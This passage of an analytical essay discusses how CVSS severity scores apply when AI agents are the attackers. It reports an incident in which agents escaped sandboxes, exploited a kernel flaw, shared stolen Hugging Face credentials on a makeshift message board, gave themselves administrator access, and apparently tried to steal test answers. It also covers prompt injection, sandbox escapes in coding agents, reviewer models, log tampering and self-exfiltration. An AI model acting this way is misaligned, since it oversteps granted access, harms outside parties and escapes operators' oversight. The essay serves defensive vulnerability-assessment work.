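For attack vector, the best precedent is the reduction from Network to Adjacent for systems that the internet can't reach. In FIRST's version 3.1 example, the score for a flaw in a MySQL database falls from 6.4 to 5.4 when the database is behind a firewall. The code is the same, but fewer attackers can reach it. If keeping attackers out can lower the score, it seems fair that letting one in should raise it.

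The argument against setting the modified attack vector to Network rests on the metric definitions. A modified metric has the same possible values as its base metric, so Network must keep the same meaning. Scoring CVE-2026-53362 as Network would imply that an attacker could exploit the flaw with traffic from another machine, which the kernel developers explicitly rule out. Giving an agent a shell doesn't change that. FIRST tells analysts to use Network or Adjacent only when a vulnerability is bound to the network stack. It scores the attack vector as Local when a browser downloads a malicious document and passes it to a vulnerable office program, because the vulnerable program is separate from the one that received the data. An agent's commands may also cross a network, but other software receives them before anything reaches the kernel.

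The definitions also count against changing the Privileges Required metric. The kernel flaw needs an ordinary user account, and the agent uses one. Under version 4.0, it makes no difference whether the operator issued the account or the attacker stole it. The value "None" is meant for an attacker with no authorisation, and the agent has been authorised, though not for this attack.

Another argument for Network relies on FIRST's guidance for software libraries, but the office-program example fits better. When analysts score a library, meaning code that other programs build in, FIRST tells them to assume a reasonable worst case. A library that converts images gets Network because programs are likely to feed it images from strangers. One could treat a kernel under a service that runs code for remote agents the same way. But a program that builds in a library becomes a single component with it,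 whereas the kernel stays separate from whatever passes on the agent's commands.

The objection is correct about attack vector. The firewall precedent concerns software that accepts traffic from a network, and only its reachability changes. None of FIRST's examples for the modified metrics changes a flaw from Local to Network because of who is already on the machine.

The argument about privileges is more evenly balanced. The version 4.0 example shows that a deployment can remove a barrier that exists elsewhere, and the operator has removed the privilege barrier for an agent. A strict analyst could reply that anyone can use the function in that example, while only agents receive accounts here. That reply is weaker when the agent is the attacker. An operator could defend a score of 8.4, written as the published vector with MPR:N added so that readers can see the change. Scores of 8.8 and 9.8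 would require a false statement about how the flaw works.

A score of 8.4 is still High, the same rating as before. Even an operator that accepts every argument about granted access will not get this flaw into the Critical band through these two metrics if it applies the published rules carefully. If it wants the patch sooner because agents run on the machine, it will have to write that into its patching policy.

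### When the firewall discount points the wrong way

The adjustment for firewalls also causes a problem. OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server, inside its research environment so that agents could install software without contacting the internet. An operator with that setup might well be confident that outsiders can't reach the server, and so lower the attack vector for the server's flaws to Adjacent.

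Setting the attack vector to Adjacent would reduce the score for the Artifactory flaw CVE-2026-66018 from 6.5 to 5.7. The reduction makes sense if the attackers are on the internet, but the agents were inside the restricted network, and the operator had deliberately given them a route to this server. Adjacent arguably describes their position accurately, since FIRST's definition includes attacks from within a limited administrative domain. However, Adjacent lowers the score to reflect that a target is hard to reach, and this was one of the few services the agents could reach easily.

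FIRST says analysts *may* make the change, so an operator doesn't have to take the lower score. An operator that considers its own agents possible attackers should probably leave the value at Network.

### Where the credentials came from

The operator issued the account discussed so far. The agents in the OpenAI incident also used credentials from other sources, and the Privileges Required metric doesn't distinguish credentials by source.

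In the simplest case, OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential so that agents could fetch packages. Agents also used it to leave messages for one another, which didn't require exploiting a flaw. For a flaw like CVE-2026-66018, which needs read access to a repository, an account like this would be enough, so Privileges Required is Low. The rule on default passwords, which would make the value None, doesn't seem to apply. FIRST extends it to default credentials that "are not unique across each environment", but OpenAI set up this credential itself, and the rule seems aimed at passwords that come with a product. An analyst could better argue for None under the Modified Privileges Required metric.

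On 10 July an agent found 14 credentials belonging to other people, all users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agent found them in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials where other agents could use them. The users had exposed these credentials themselves. Although anyone on the internet could have found them, a flaw in Hugging Face's systems that requires a user account would still have privileges required set to Low. FIRST treats the way an attacker gets access as irrelevant. It gives free trial accounts as an example, and finding a credential in a public file is another.

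Agents exploited flaws to take a third set of credentials, this time production credentials from Hugging Face's servers, and shared those too. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol then found one on the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. It didn't need to exploit anything to get the credential, because another agent had already done so.

On 19 July, in a separate run from the one that used the kernel flaw, agents based on a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in an Artifactory cache that anyone could read without logging in. They used the keys to give themselves administrator access. A network flaw that only an administrator can exploit, with High impact throughout, would be rated High for privileges required and score 7.2, compared with 9.8 if it needed no privileges. The 2.6-point difference reflects how hard it normally is to become an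 administrator, but these agents could do it with keys from a public cache.

If an attacker gained access through another flaw, CVSS can score the two flaws as a chain. In FIRST's worked example for version 3.1, the local flaw has the same vector as CVE-2026-53362. The remote flaw exploited first needs no account but does need a user's help, so the formula gives the chain 8.8. If no user's help were needed, the score would be 9.8.

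This may matter for the kernel flaw itself. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*, describes the agents escaping the Artifactory container, and OpenAI's account also places them there. OpenAI had meant agents to use Artifactory from their own sandboxes, not to run code inside it, so the agents had probably got in through an earlier exploit. If they had, an analyst could score the whole attack as a chain and take the attack vector from the Artifactory flaw. With Network as the vector and no user interaction, the score would be 8.8 if the Artifactory flaw required a basic account and 9.8 if it required none.

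An agent that breaks into a container and then exploits the kernel can be part of an attack scored at 9.8. If the operator puts the agent in the container to begin with, the most defensible score for the same kernel exploit is 8.4, which is a little odd because the second agent has less work to do. The 9.8 is valid because it covers a chain of two flaws, both of which the analyst has to list. But a chain has to begin with a flaw, and neither granted access nor a token left in a public dataset is one.

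It is also unclear how far a chain extends when several agents are involved. FIRST describes chaining as exploiting multiple vulnerabilities "in the course of a single attack". An agent that steals a credential and uses it would qualify if using it involved a second flaw. If another agent finds the credential days later in a separate evaluation, an analyst could treat its actions as a continuation of the first attack or treat it as a new attacker who already has an account. Treating them as a continuation can give a much higher score.

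The origin of a credential also determines who can withdraw it. OpenAI could withdraw its shared account by itself, and on 5 and 6 July it removed the credential from new workloads. It could not withdraw the Hugging Face credentials, so when its staff found some of them among the agents' files on 20 July, they had to contact Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while investigating its own break-in.

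## Attack complexity and user interaction when the attacker is a model

An agent that already has a shell and an account may still fail to exploit a flaw because the attack depends on timing, on a secret the agent doesn't hold, or on another person clicking something first. CVSS 3.1 scores timing and secrets under attack complexity, which version 4.0 splits into attack complexity and attack requirements. Both versions score the need for another person's action under user interaction. These obstacles may protect a system less than the score implies, because agents can retry for much longer than most people would and often work alongside programs and other agents that act on what they write.

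### What analysts assume about the attacker's effort

In version 3.1, a High value for attack complexity cuts the exploitability part of the score by 43%. It would lower the score of the kernel flaw CVE-2026-53362 from 7.8 to 7.0, and a score of 9.8 to 8.1.

According to a footnote in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1*, High attack complexity means only that the attacker must make "some amount of additional effort". A race condition that an attacker wins on the third try therefore gets the same value as one that takes three thousand tries.

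Version 4.0 states more explicitly that attack complexity "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs. Complexity can still be High if the attack needs a secret specific to the target, which FIRST defines as information that no amount of reconnaissance would reveal. The attacker must therefore use another attack to get the secret and repeat that attack for every new target.

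These values also matter much less in 4.0 for the most severe flaws. Two flaws in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, have 4.0 vectors that differ only in attack complexity and attack requirements. Intruder's *CVE-2026-50548* lists a score of 9.3, with Low complexity and no attack requirements. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) lists 9.2, with High complexity and requirements Present. For a flaw like this, difficult conditions lower the score by 0.1 points in 4.0, compared with 1.7 points in 3.1.

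Analysts already assume that the attacker knows the flaw and the target well and has whatever skill the attack takes. They also don't count the amount of effort required, so they are in effect assuming a patient attacker, which fits a persistent model better than it fits most criminals.

### Retrying, copies and inside knowledge

If each try at an attack has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 tries and above 99.9% after 898, one for each task in ExploitGym. A person might give up or attract attention long before that, but an agent can continue for as long as its operator pays for the computing, and hundreds of copies can try at once.

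Version 3.1 gives repeated exploitation as an example of High complexity, so an analyst can't lower the complexity just because the attacker will keep trying. One could argue that an attacker with a 99.9% chance of success can "expect repeatable success", which is how FIRST describes Low complexity, but the same argument would apply to a human with a script that retries automatically.

Repeated attempts by copies of a model aren't really independent, because the copies tend to fail in similar ways. OpenAI found 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved, despite many attempts. ExploitGym's developers had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible.

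The agents rarely gave up on these tasks. Unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. OpenAI also varied how much reasoning the agents could do, sometimes allowing far more than its public products offer, and found that agents were more likely to take part in the message board at higher reasoning effort. It concluded that the hard tasks were a significant reason models probed their sandboxes.

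The agents' persistence did not get them through these 198 tasks, but it led them to attack other targets. ExploitGym's difficulty made them more likely to look for flaws in Artifactory and the kernel, though it did not make those flaws easier to exploit. A base score doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to look for a flaw. The figures come from one company's incident, and OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, so other models may behave differently.

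Copies can also build on each other's work. On 8 May, an agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. By 26 May, agents had succeeded, partly by using information that others had posted. This matters to a defender, who might have been reassured by the first failure, but it doesn't change the score because the analyst already assumes an attacker who knows everything about the flaw.

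An agent can also learn about its environment from inside by reading configuration files and checking software versions, as OpenAI's agents did before exploiting the kernel flaw. The kernel developers' value of Low for Attack Complexity seems right, because adapting an exploit to a known kernel version requires no secret and the analyst assumes that the attacker knows the configuration. An analyst might consider High because the agents had to adapt a public exploit, and FIRST says that a flaw requiring "non-trivial customization" is more complex than one that doesn't. OpenAI doesn't say how much work the customisation took.

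Secrets specific to the target are harder to score, because an operator may have stored one where every agent can read it, while most attackers would still have to steal it. The published Attack Complexity should remain High, but the operator could reasonably set Modified Attack Complexity to Low for its own deployment. This wouldn't apply to a password or access token, because FIRST scores getting past authentication under Privileges Required.

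### A disagreement over one sandbox escape

Analysts have disagreed about the attack complexity of a real sandbox escape. CVE-2026-26268 is an earlier flaw in Cursor that let an agent write to settings used by Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Git could then run commands outside the sandbox. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) reproduces two version 3.1 assessments. GitHub, which assigned the identifier, set both attack complexity and privileges required to High and published a score of 8.1, although its vector works out at 8.0. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) set both to Low, for a score of 9.9. Changing only attack complexity to Low in GitHub's assessment would raise the score to 9.1, closing more than half of the gap.

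GitHub gives no reason for choosing High. The description refers to "a malicious agent (ie prompt injection)", so GitHub may have counted the difficulty of planting instructions that the agent would follow. An outsider has to plant them, and the attempt may fail. A model acting on its own doesn't have to, and it already has the basic access needed to write the settings. NVD's Low values for these two metrics therefore fit better when the model is the attacker, whether or not NVD had that case in mind. CISA answered "no" to the SSVC question about automation for the same flaw. That answer also makes more sense for an outsider, who must get instructions to many different agents.

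### The Graph of Effort

Since CVSS ignores how hard an attacker has to work, some researchers have tried to measure effort separately. Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, proposed a score for how much effort an attacker needs to use AI against a given flaw. They divide an attack into four steps: finding victims, preparing the attack, delivering it and carrying it out. For each step, the analyst asks up to three yes-or-no questions:

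1. Do ready-to-use AI tools or models exist for this step? If so, the step scores 0.
2. If not, are there datasets or training set-ups for building a suitable model? If so, it scores 1.
3. If not, can the attacker generate training data automatically? If so, it scores 2, and otherwise 3.

The flaw's overall score is the lowest score of any step, so 0 means AI is easy to use in at least one step of the attack. Analysts can skip steps that don't apply.

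Mehra and colleagues work through two examples. The first, a flaw in the login page of a service-desk program, has a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.3. Finding victims scores 2 because an attacker would have to train a model to recognise the program's login pages. Preparing and delivering the attack both score 0 because existing language models can do them, so the flaw's overall score is 0. The second is a flaw in a Juniper network switch that lets a user with a basic local account interrupt traffic. It scores 3 because an outsider would need physical access or a contact inside the organisation to learn whether the organisation owned such a switch, and the analyst skips the other three steps.

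Taking the minimum is questionable because an attacker usually has to complete every step, so an easy step doesn't help much if another is impossible. Mehra and colleagues defend the minimum as a worst case, allow a weighted average instead, and acknowledge that their method still needs testing against real attacks.

The larger problem is that the method assumes a human attacker. It treats AI as a tool that "assists" an attacker who knows AI broadly but has too little time to assemble training data by hand. If the model is the attacker, the first question is almost redundant, because the attacker is already a ready-to-use AI system. Any step an existing agent can perform would score 0, and the method would do little to distinguish one flaw from another.

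Mehra and colleagues write that an organisation ranking flaws by this method alone could ignore the Juniper switch flaw. That may be sensible if the attacker must first discover that the switch exists. But a company might give an agent a basic account on its switches so that it can help manage them. That agent wouldn't have to find a victim, so the step that produced the score of 3 would no longer apply.

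### When another person's action counts

FIRST's definition of user interaction requires help from "a human user, other than the attacker". Only that user has to be human, so a model can be the attacker.

The definition also includes "or user-initiated process", so a program can count as user interaction if a person started it, although FIRST doesn't say how recently or for what purpose. One of version 4.0's examples of Passive interaction helps a little. In it, a user runs an application that calls a malicious program already planted on the system.

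In CVSS 3.1, requiring user interaction lowers exploitability by exactly as much as requiring Low privileges does when scope is Unchanged. Two Cursor flaws, both scored 8.8, illustrate this. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-64109* describes an attack that works when a victim downloads a project and opens it. It requires user interaction but no privileges. The flaw in *CVE-2025-64108* lets an attacker overwrite files that Cursor should change only with human approval. It requires Low privileges but no user interaction.

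For an agent, the definitions give these values:

| What triggers the exploit | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves the agent's request | Required | Active |
| The agent acts under permission given in advance | None | None |
| A trusted program runs the agent's file when a user does something ordinary | Required | Passive |
| A trusted program runs the file without any user action | None | None |
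| Another agent, already running, takes the step | None | None |

### An operator approves the action

Many coding agents ask for approval before running a risky command. If a flaw can be exploited only after the operator clicks "approve", User Interaction is Active in CVSS 4.0 and Required in 3.1, because the operator is a human other than the attacker and has taken a conscious step. This holds even if the agent described the action misleadingly. The value is also the same if the operator refuses nine requests and accepts the tenth, since CVSS doesn't measure how likely people are to agree.

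Operators often turn approval requests off so that the agent can work uninterrupted, and the agent then needs no one's help during an attack. FIRST tells analysts to assume any configuration the attack requires, so a flaw that can be exploited only when approval requests are off should have user interaction set to None. The value is also None if the flaw lets the agent bypass the approval request, as in CVE-2025-64108. According to the CVE record, an attacker must combine this flaw with prompt injection or a "malicious model". It is one of the few records that mention the model itself as a possible source of the attack.

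GitHub set User Interaction to None for CVE-2026-50548, although giving the agent a task could also look like user interaction, since the agent would do nothing without it. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026), a malicious agent could exploit the flaw "with no user interaction beyond a benign prompt". GitHub's score seems correct when the model is the attacker, because the user asked for ordinary work and took no part in the exploit.

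Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions. The second model can approve an action, block it, or refer it to the user for confirmation. User interaction is None if the model approves the action itself, because no human has participated, and Active if it refers the decision to the user.

The reviewer may still count in the score as a defence. In CVSS 4.0, attack complexity is High if the attacker must get past a security measure built into the product, while measures specific to one deployment go into the environmental metrics. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the Hugging Face incident. An operator that uses such a reviewer could therefore argue for High modified attack complexity, if the reviewer checks the actions that the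 exploit depends on.

### A trusted program acts on the agent's file

A sandbox usually lets a coding agent edit the project it is working on. Programs outside the sandbox on the developer's computer may read the same files and treat some of them as instructions. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways out of the sandbox that the security firm Pillar found in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

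In four of the seven, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program later acted on it outside the sandbox. In the other three, the agent's own commands were enough. The agent used a background service with wider access, operating-system features that the sandbox had left open, or a command that skipped approval because its name was on a list of safe commands.

The values for the first group depend on why the trusted program ran. If it ran because the developer opened a project or used the editor normally, the case closely resembles FIRST's example of an application that calls a planted program, and Passive is right. If it ran automatically, the agent didn't need anyone to act, and the value should be None.

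GitHub's published values don't follow this distinction consistently. GitHub set user interaction to None for the Git flaw CVE-2026-26268 because Git runs the commands automatically. For one of Pillar's findings, NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) lists a GitHub score of 8.5 with user interaction Passive, even though the commands run when the agent finishes its turn, without separate approval from the user. The record covers both a malicious project and a file created by the agent. Passive suits the malicious project, because a developer has to open it. None is easier to defend when the agent creates the file itself and then finishes its turn.

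A second finding involves an add-on to Cursor that runs a program the agent has replaced. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) scores it 7.7, with user interaction Passive and attack requirements Present. It is unclear from the record whether the developer has to do anything before the add-on runs, so either Passive or None could be right for user interaction. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) gives the same score and values to a finding about a background service. In that case the agent can escape "without an additional permission prompt", and the description includes no action by anyone else, so user interaction is None when the attacker is the model.

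The attack requirements value for the background-service flaw is also debatable. The escape works only if two other programs are installed, which may be why GitHub chose Present. But FIRST's rule is to assume the necessary configuration, which would make the value None. GitHub seems to have applied this rule to CVE-2025-64108, which has Low attack complexity even though it affects only computers with a particular file system.

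An analyst who treats the model as the attacker should score the background-service flaw with a Local attack vector and Low privileges required, for the reasons that applied to the kernel flaw. The published vector uses Network and None for these metrics, which describe an outsider. Keeping those values and changing only user interaction, from Passive to None, would raise the score from 7.7 to 9.2, which would be misleading. With all three changes, the score is no higher than 7.7. The agent needs no help from a user, but it does need the access its operator gave it, and version 4.0 gives its highest level of exploitability only to flaws that need neither.

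The vendors also assumed an outside attacker when they judged the findings. Cursor fixed its flaws, and OpenAI fixed one in Codex and paid a reward for a high-severity bug. Google downgraded both Antigravity reports because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. In one case, it said an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusted a project containing planted instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports Pillar's reply that trusting such a project is the everyday risk these tools create.

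Both sides are discussing how easily someone could trick the agent. If the agent chose on its own to exploit the flaw, nobody would have to trust a poisoned project, and Google's stated reason for the downgrade would no longer apply. Pillar's findings don't show that any of these agents would exploit the flaw unprompted.

### Another agent takes the step

One agent may also prepare an attack that another completes. On 11 July, an agent at OpenAI confirmed that it could make one of Hugging Face's servers run commands, but didn't run any. Another agent soon used the same method to run a command. The second agent was exploiting the flaw for its own purposes, so an analyst would treat it as the attacker and set user interaction to None.

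The second agent might instead be unaware of the attack. For example, its normal work might include running a program that the first agent had altered. On the plain wording, the value is still None because the second agent isn't a human user. The same applies to automated systems, such as the one that could have started the substituted container image in CVE-2026-66384.

The phrase "user-initiated process" leaves some room for the opposite view. Someone at the company started the second agent, just as someone starts an application that calls a planted program. If the first agent has altered the file and the exploit then can't proceed until an operator launches the second, Passive is a fair choice in 4.0, as is Required in 3.1.

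Those values are harder to justify for an agent that was already running or that starts on a schedule. A person starts almost every program at some point, including the servers that attackers reach over the internet, yet FIRST gives a remote attacker sending traffic to a target system as an example of no user interaction. If starting a program counted as user interaction, almost no flaw could have the value None.

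## Scoring effects outside the sandbox

The CVSS impact metrics describe what an attacker damages, and when an agent escapes a sandbox, most of the damage usually occurs outside it. CVSS 3.1 accounts for this with the Scope metric, while version 4.0 has the analyst rate the impact on the vulnerable system and on any subsequent systems separately.

### When an escape changes the scope

A sandbox escape changes the scope if it causes harm outside the sandbox. According to FIRST's version 3.1 guidance, the flaw is usually in the component that enforces the sandbox, because a flaw in the confined program alone couldn't cause harm outside a working sandbox.

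The scope of the kernel flaw CVE-2026-53362, which the kernel's developers scored as Unchanged, is hard to judge. Containers on a Linux machine normally share its kernel, which enforces each container's limits. An agent that takes over the kernel from inside a container has clearly crossed a boundary. But the kernel already controlled everything on the machine, so on a strict reading the agent has affected only resources under the same security authority.

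The developers' choice makes sense for the general case, in which an ordinary user becomes an administrator. An operator that relies on containers to confine agents could reasonably set the modified scope metric to Changed, which would raise the score from 7.8 to 8.8. Also setting modified privileges required to None would raise it to 9.4, which is in the Critical band. The adjustments for granted access could not raise the score that far without the scope change.

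Analysts can disagree about scope. In one case, a vendor chose Changed, but NVD chose Unchanged and commented, "No identification of security boundaries being crossed." A vendor that wants others to accept Changed for a sandbox escape should probably name the boundary in the description.

Scope can also stay Unchanged when users already have some access across the boundary. FIRST describes an application that gives users restricted access to shared resources, such as operating-system files. If an attacker exploits a flaw to reach more of those files, scope is Unchanged because a valid path across the boundary already existed. Scope does change if a web application lets users edit only its own pages and a flaw exposes unrelated system files. An operator who shares a host folder with an agent has created a valid path, so stealing a forbidden file through that folder may score lower than stealing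 the same file from within a fully closed sandbox.

According to SecurityWeek's *FIRST Releases CVSS 4.0 Vuln Scoring Standard*, FIRST intended CVSS 4.0 to remove ambiguity about downstream effects. The analyst must now state which losses each system suffered, but still has to decide where one system ends and another begins. FIRST defines a system by its coherent function and set of security policies, and treats a component that serves only one system as part of that system. For example, a database used only by a smart speaker is part of the speaker.

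By that rule, a sandbox built into a coding tool is part of the tool, and the developer's computer is a subsequent system. If GitHub had scored the OpenClaude flaw this way and rated the computer's loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as High, the version 4.0 score would have been 10 instead of 9.3.

### What scope adds to the score

The vector AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/C:H/I:N/A:N shows the effect of scope alone. It describes a network flaw that gives a basic user restricted information and does nothing else. With scope Changed, the 3.1 formulas from FIRST give:

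- Impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 3.993
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 3.110

| | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 3.595 | 3.993 |
| Exploitability | 2.835 | 3.110 |
| Sum | 6.430 | 7.102 |
| After the 1.08 multiplier | does not apply | 7.671 |
| Base score | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.7 (High) |

Nearly half of the increase comes from the multiplier and about a third from the impact formula. The rest comes from the Privileges Required metric, because needing a basic account lowers exploitability by 20% when scope is Changed, compared with 27% when it is Unchanged.

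CVSS 3.1 has only one set of impact values, so after a scope change the analyst rates the impact on whichever component was harmed more. If an escape leaves the sandbox running normally but exposes every file on the host, the analyst rates the impact on the host.

### Internet access

Suppose an agent exploits a flaw to reach the internet and then does nothing. The escape violates a security policy, so the flaw is a vulnerability under the definition that Spring and colleagues use. But if the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all rated None, the CVSS 3.1 score is 0, even with scope Changed. The version 4.0 glossary from FIRST rules out a base score of 0 when users or operators must act to address the flaw. An operator would surely have to fix this one, so the analyst needs to identify some loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

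The effect could be scored as a loss of integrity. The server that was supposed to block the agent has lost integrity if the agent altered the server's settings, but the case is weaker if the server only passed on traffic it should have refused. FIRST's definition of High integrity impact includes "a complete loss of protection", but its example is an attacker who can modify any protected file.

Confidentiality seems to fit better, because it covers disclosure to unauthorised people and the agent can now send out anything it can read. The agent can't read anything new, but FIRST counts other negative outcomes as well as increased access. The rating depends on what was in the sandbox. Public test files would justify little or no confidentiality impact, while source code or passwords could justify High. The operator knows what was there and can adjust the environmental metrics, but the vendor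 generally doesn't know.

Internet access can also lead to much worse harm. In the OpenAI incident, agents went on to break into Hugging Face's systems. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) writes that the model was trying to steal the answers to its test. A base score for the flaw that gave the agents internet access shouldn't include what happened at Hugging Face, because a vendor scoring a package server can't be confident that some other company is vulnerable. For scoring, internet access is therefore mainly a step towards later impacts, though it also causes a confidentiality loss if the sandbox held anything secret.

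### Altered or missing logs

FIRST treats deleting files as a loss of integrity rather than availability. In its example, an attacker deletes all the files on a website, and only integrity suffers because the web service is still running. By the same reasoning, altering or deleting logs is a loss of integrity, and availability suffers if the attacker stops the monitoring service itself.

FIRST also counts repudiation as an integrity loss, meaning that someone can take an important action and then deny it because the system has no adequate record. In FIRST's example, one of several administrators gives an outsider secret access, and poor logging hides which one did it. The culprit never exceeded their own privileges, but the logging flaw still has an integrity impact. The same applies when an attacker impersonates another user with equal rights.

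This rule suits agents well because an agent may do serious damage with its granted access alone. It wouldn't cover the Artifactory credential that OpenAI gave to many workloads, though, because sharing it was the operator's choice and not a software flaw. Sharing an account can still make it harder to tell which agent acted.

An operator can also give its logs more weight. According to FIRST, systems whose data is used directly for risk decisions should have an integrity requirement of at least Medium, and higher if the decisions are more serious. An operator that uses logs to decide when to stop an agent could justify a High requirement. In version 3.1, a network flaw that lets a basic user rewrite those logs scores 6.5 by default and 8.3 with a High integrity requirement. In version 4.0, the default is already High unless the operator lowers it.

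These values describe the damage to the logs but not the resulting risk that the operator will miss an attack on any machine those logs cover. FIRST allows subsequent impacts for components that protect other systems, such as firewalls, but only if the attack affects those systems. Blinding a monitor therefore adds no subsequent impact until further harm occurs. If an agent avoids notice without altering a log or stopping a service, there is no integrity or availability loss to record.

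### Stolen credentials and copied weights

The theft of an administrator's password is a High confidentiality loss whether a criminal or a model takes it. Under FIRST's guidance, a system that stores unencrypted login credentials, including those embedded in scripts, should also have a High confidentiality requirement. In version 3.1, that requirement raises the score of the vector in the table from 6.5 to 8.3, or from 7.7 to 9.8 if scope is Changed.

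A vendor usually can't know which systems a stolen password gives access to. An operator may know that its agents can reach one of those systems, and in CVSS 4.0 it can record the expected damage there by modifying the subsequent-system impacts.

Model weights are confidential data unless the developer has published them. Stealing them would normally rate High because disclosure would cause direct, serious harm. An agent doesn't necessarily have access to the weights it runs on, so obtaining the files would count as a gain.

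Self-exfiltration differs from theft by a competitor because the concern is partly that the model could keep running where its developer can't stop or correct it. For example, if a model with publicly available weights copied itself to an outside server, it wouldn't breach confidentiality, since anyone could already download the same files, but the operator might be unable to shut down the copy.

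CVSS could record some of the effects on the outside server. FIRST counts the consumption of processor time and disk space as an availability impact, so an unauthorised copy's use of those resources could count as one. A developer can't reliably recall copied weights the way it can replace a password, but the supplemental recovery metric may not capture this problem. It measures whether a service can be restored after an attack, and the original model may never have stopped working.

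### Chains of moderate flaws

FIRST offers chaining as guidance for analysts, not as a formal metric. For example, a package server might have two flaws, scored here under version 3.1. The first lets a basic user run code on the server over the network, with Low losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and scores 6.3. The second lets code already running on the server read secret files on the host. It has a Local attack vector, Low privileges required, Changed scope and a High confidentiality loss, and scores 6.5.

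Both flaws are rated Medium, so an operator that urgently patches only High and Critical flaws would leave both for later. But together they let a basic user on the network read the host's secrets. FIRST's method combines the exploitability of the code-execution flaw with the scope and impact of the file-reading flaw. This gives the vector in the table with scope Changed, which scores 7.7 (High).

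Scoring the two flaws separately understates the severity of this path because each score is lowered by a limitation that the other flaw removes. The file-reading flaw scores lower because it requires local access, which the code-execution flaw provides. The code-execution flaw scores lower because its direct effects are minor, but the attacker can then use the file-reading flaw.

A chained score can also overstate the danger. If the file-reading flaw depended on winning a race condition, its own score would fall to 5.6. The chain would still score 7.7, because its exploitability values come from the other flaw. The number of steps in the chain doesn't affect its score either.

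A vendor can warn about a chained attack without knowing its whole path. FIRST allows an analyst to list general types of flaw that attackers often combine with the one being scored. For a flaw at the edge of an agent's sandbox, the vendor could list flaws that give a local user administrator rights. FIRST describes chaining as a way to score attacks on "a host or application", so chaining is less suited to an attack that continues into another company.

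### Safety and human control

CVSS 4.0 has two ways to record physical danger to people. A vendor can set the supplemental safety metric to Present or Negligible, which doesn't change the score. An operator can set the environmental metric for a subsequent system's integrity or availability to Safety, which can raise the score.

FIRST takes its threshold from IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. A flaw meets the threshold only if exploiting it would predictably result in at least a major injury to one person. A flaw that lets an agent alter a hospital's drug pumps might qualify, but one that lets an agent reach the internet from a software-testing sandbox generally wouldn't, even if someone could imagine it eventually causing deaths.

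FIRST's definition of a reasonable worst case also excludes "unreasonable high-impact low-likelihood paths". Some AI researchers worry about this kind of outcome, in which a model escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. They might dispute that the path to it is unreasonable or unlikely, and CVSS analysts have no agreed way to settle the dispute.

The existing metrics cover loss of control over a computer well, but they only partly cover loss of control over a model. An agent with full administrative control of a computer can read and change everything and shut the owner out, so confidentiality, integrity and availability are all High. The metrics also cover an agent that disables the mechanism for stopping it, because that mechanism has lost availability or integrity. But if the agent has copied itself elsewhere, the mechanism may work perfectly on the original and have no effect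 on the copy, and none of the defined impacts covers the operator's inability to stop that copy.

FIRST allows others to extend CVSS with new groups of metrics, provided they don't change the existing definitions and formulas. Scoring loss of human control would need such an extension, because broadening the availability metric to include it would change what that metric means.

### Severity and total risk

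A defender of CVSS could reply that none of this is a defect, because severity scores were never meant to measure total risk. FIRST says a full risk assessment should also consider exposure and threat. It treats financial losses, the number of customers affected and threats to life or property as outside the scope of CVSS, although version 4.0 can record predictable injuries.

This reply is right about how likely a model is to try to escape, and about the long-term consequences if it succeeds. It is less convincing about the immediate result of an exploit, which the impact metrics are supposed to describe. If an operator can no longer stop a running copy of its model, that is a direct consequence of the attack as well as a risk of something worse.

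People also use the scores for more than FIRST recommends. FIRST's guide notes that merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. Under a rule like that, an effect that CVSS can't record can't change whether a flaw passes.

The CVSS SIG suggests that organisations can use the supplemental metrics to set up a separate process for flaws that threaten human safety, cause permanent damage or expose highly valuable information. An operator could send flaws in its agents' sandboxes through the same process, but it would have to identify them from its own records of where agents run, because no CVSS metric shows whether a component helps contain an agent.

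## Worked example: the Artifactory flaws that OpenAI's models exploited

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is the best-documented case for checking these scoring choices. OpenAI models under test escaped their sandboxes through Artifactory, JFrog's package server, and then broke into Hugging Face. JFrog has since published dozens of Artifactory flaws with scores, and OpenAI has described what its agents did to the server. But OpenAI gives a CVE number for only one of the Artifactory flaws that its agents exploited, and that flaw has a base score of 5.3.

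### From the first notes to the disclosure

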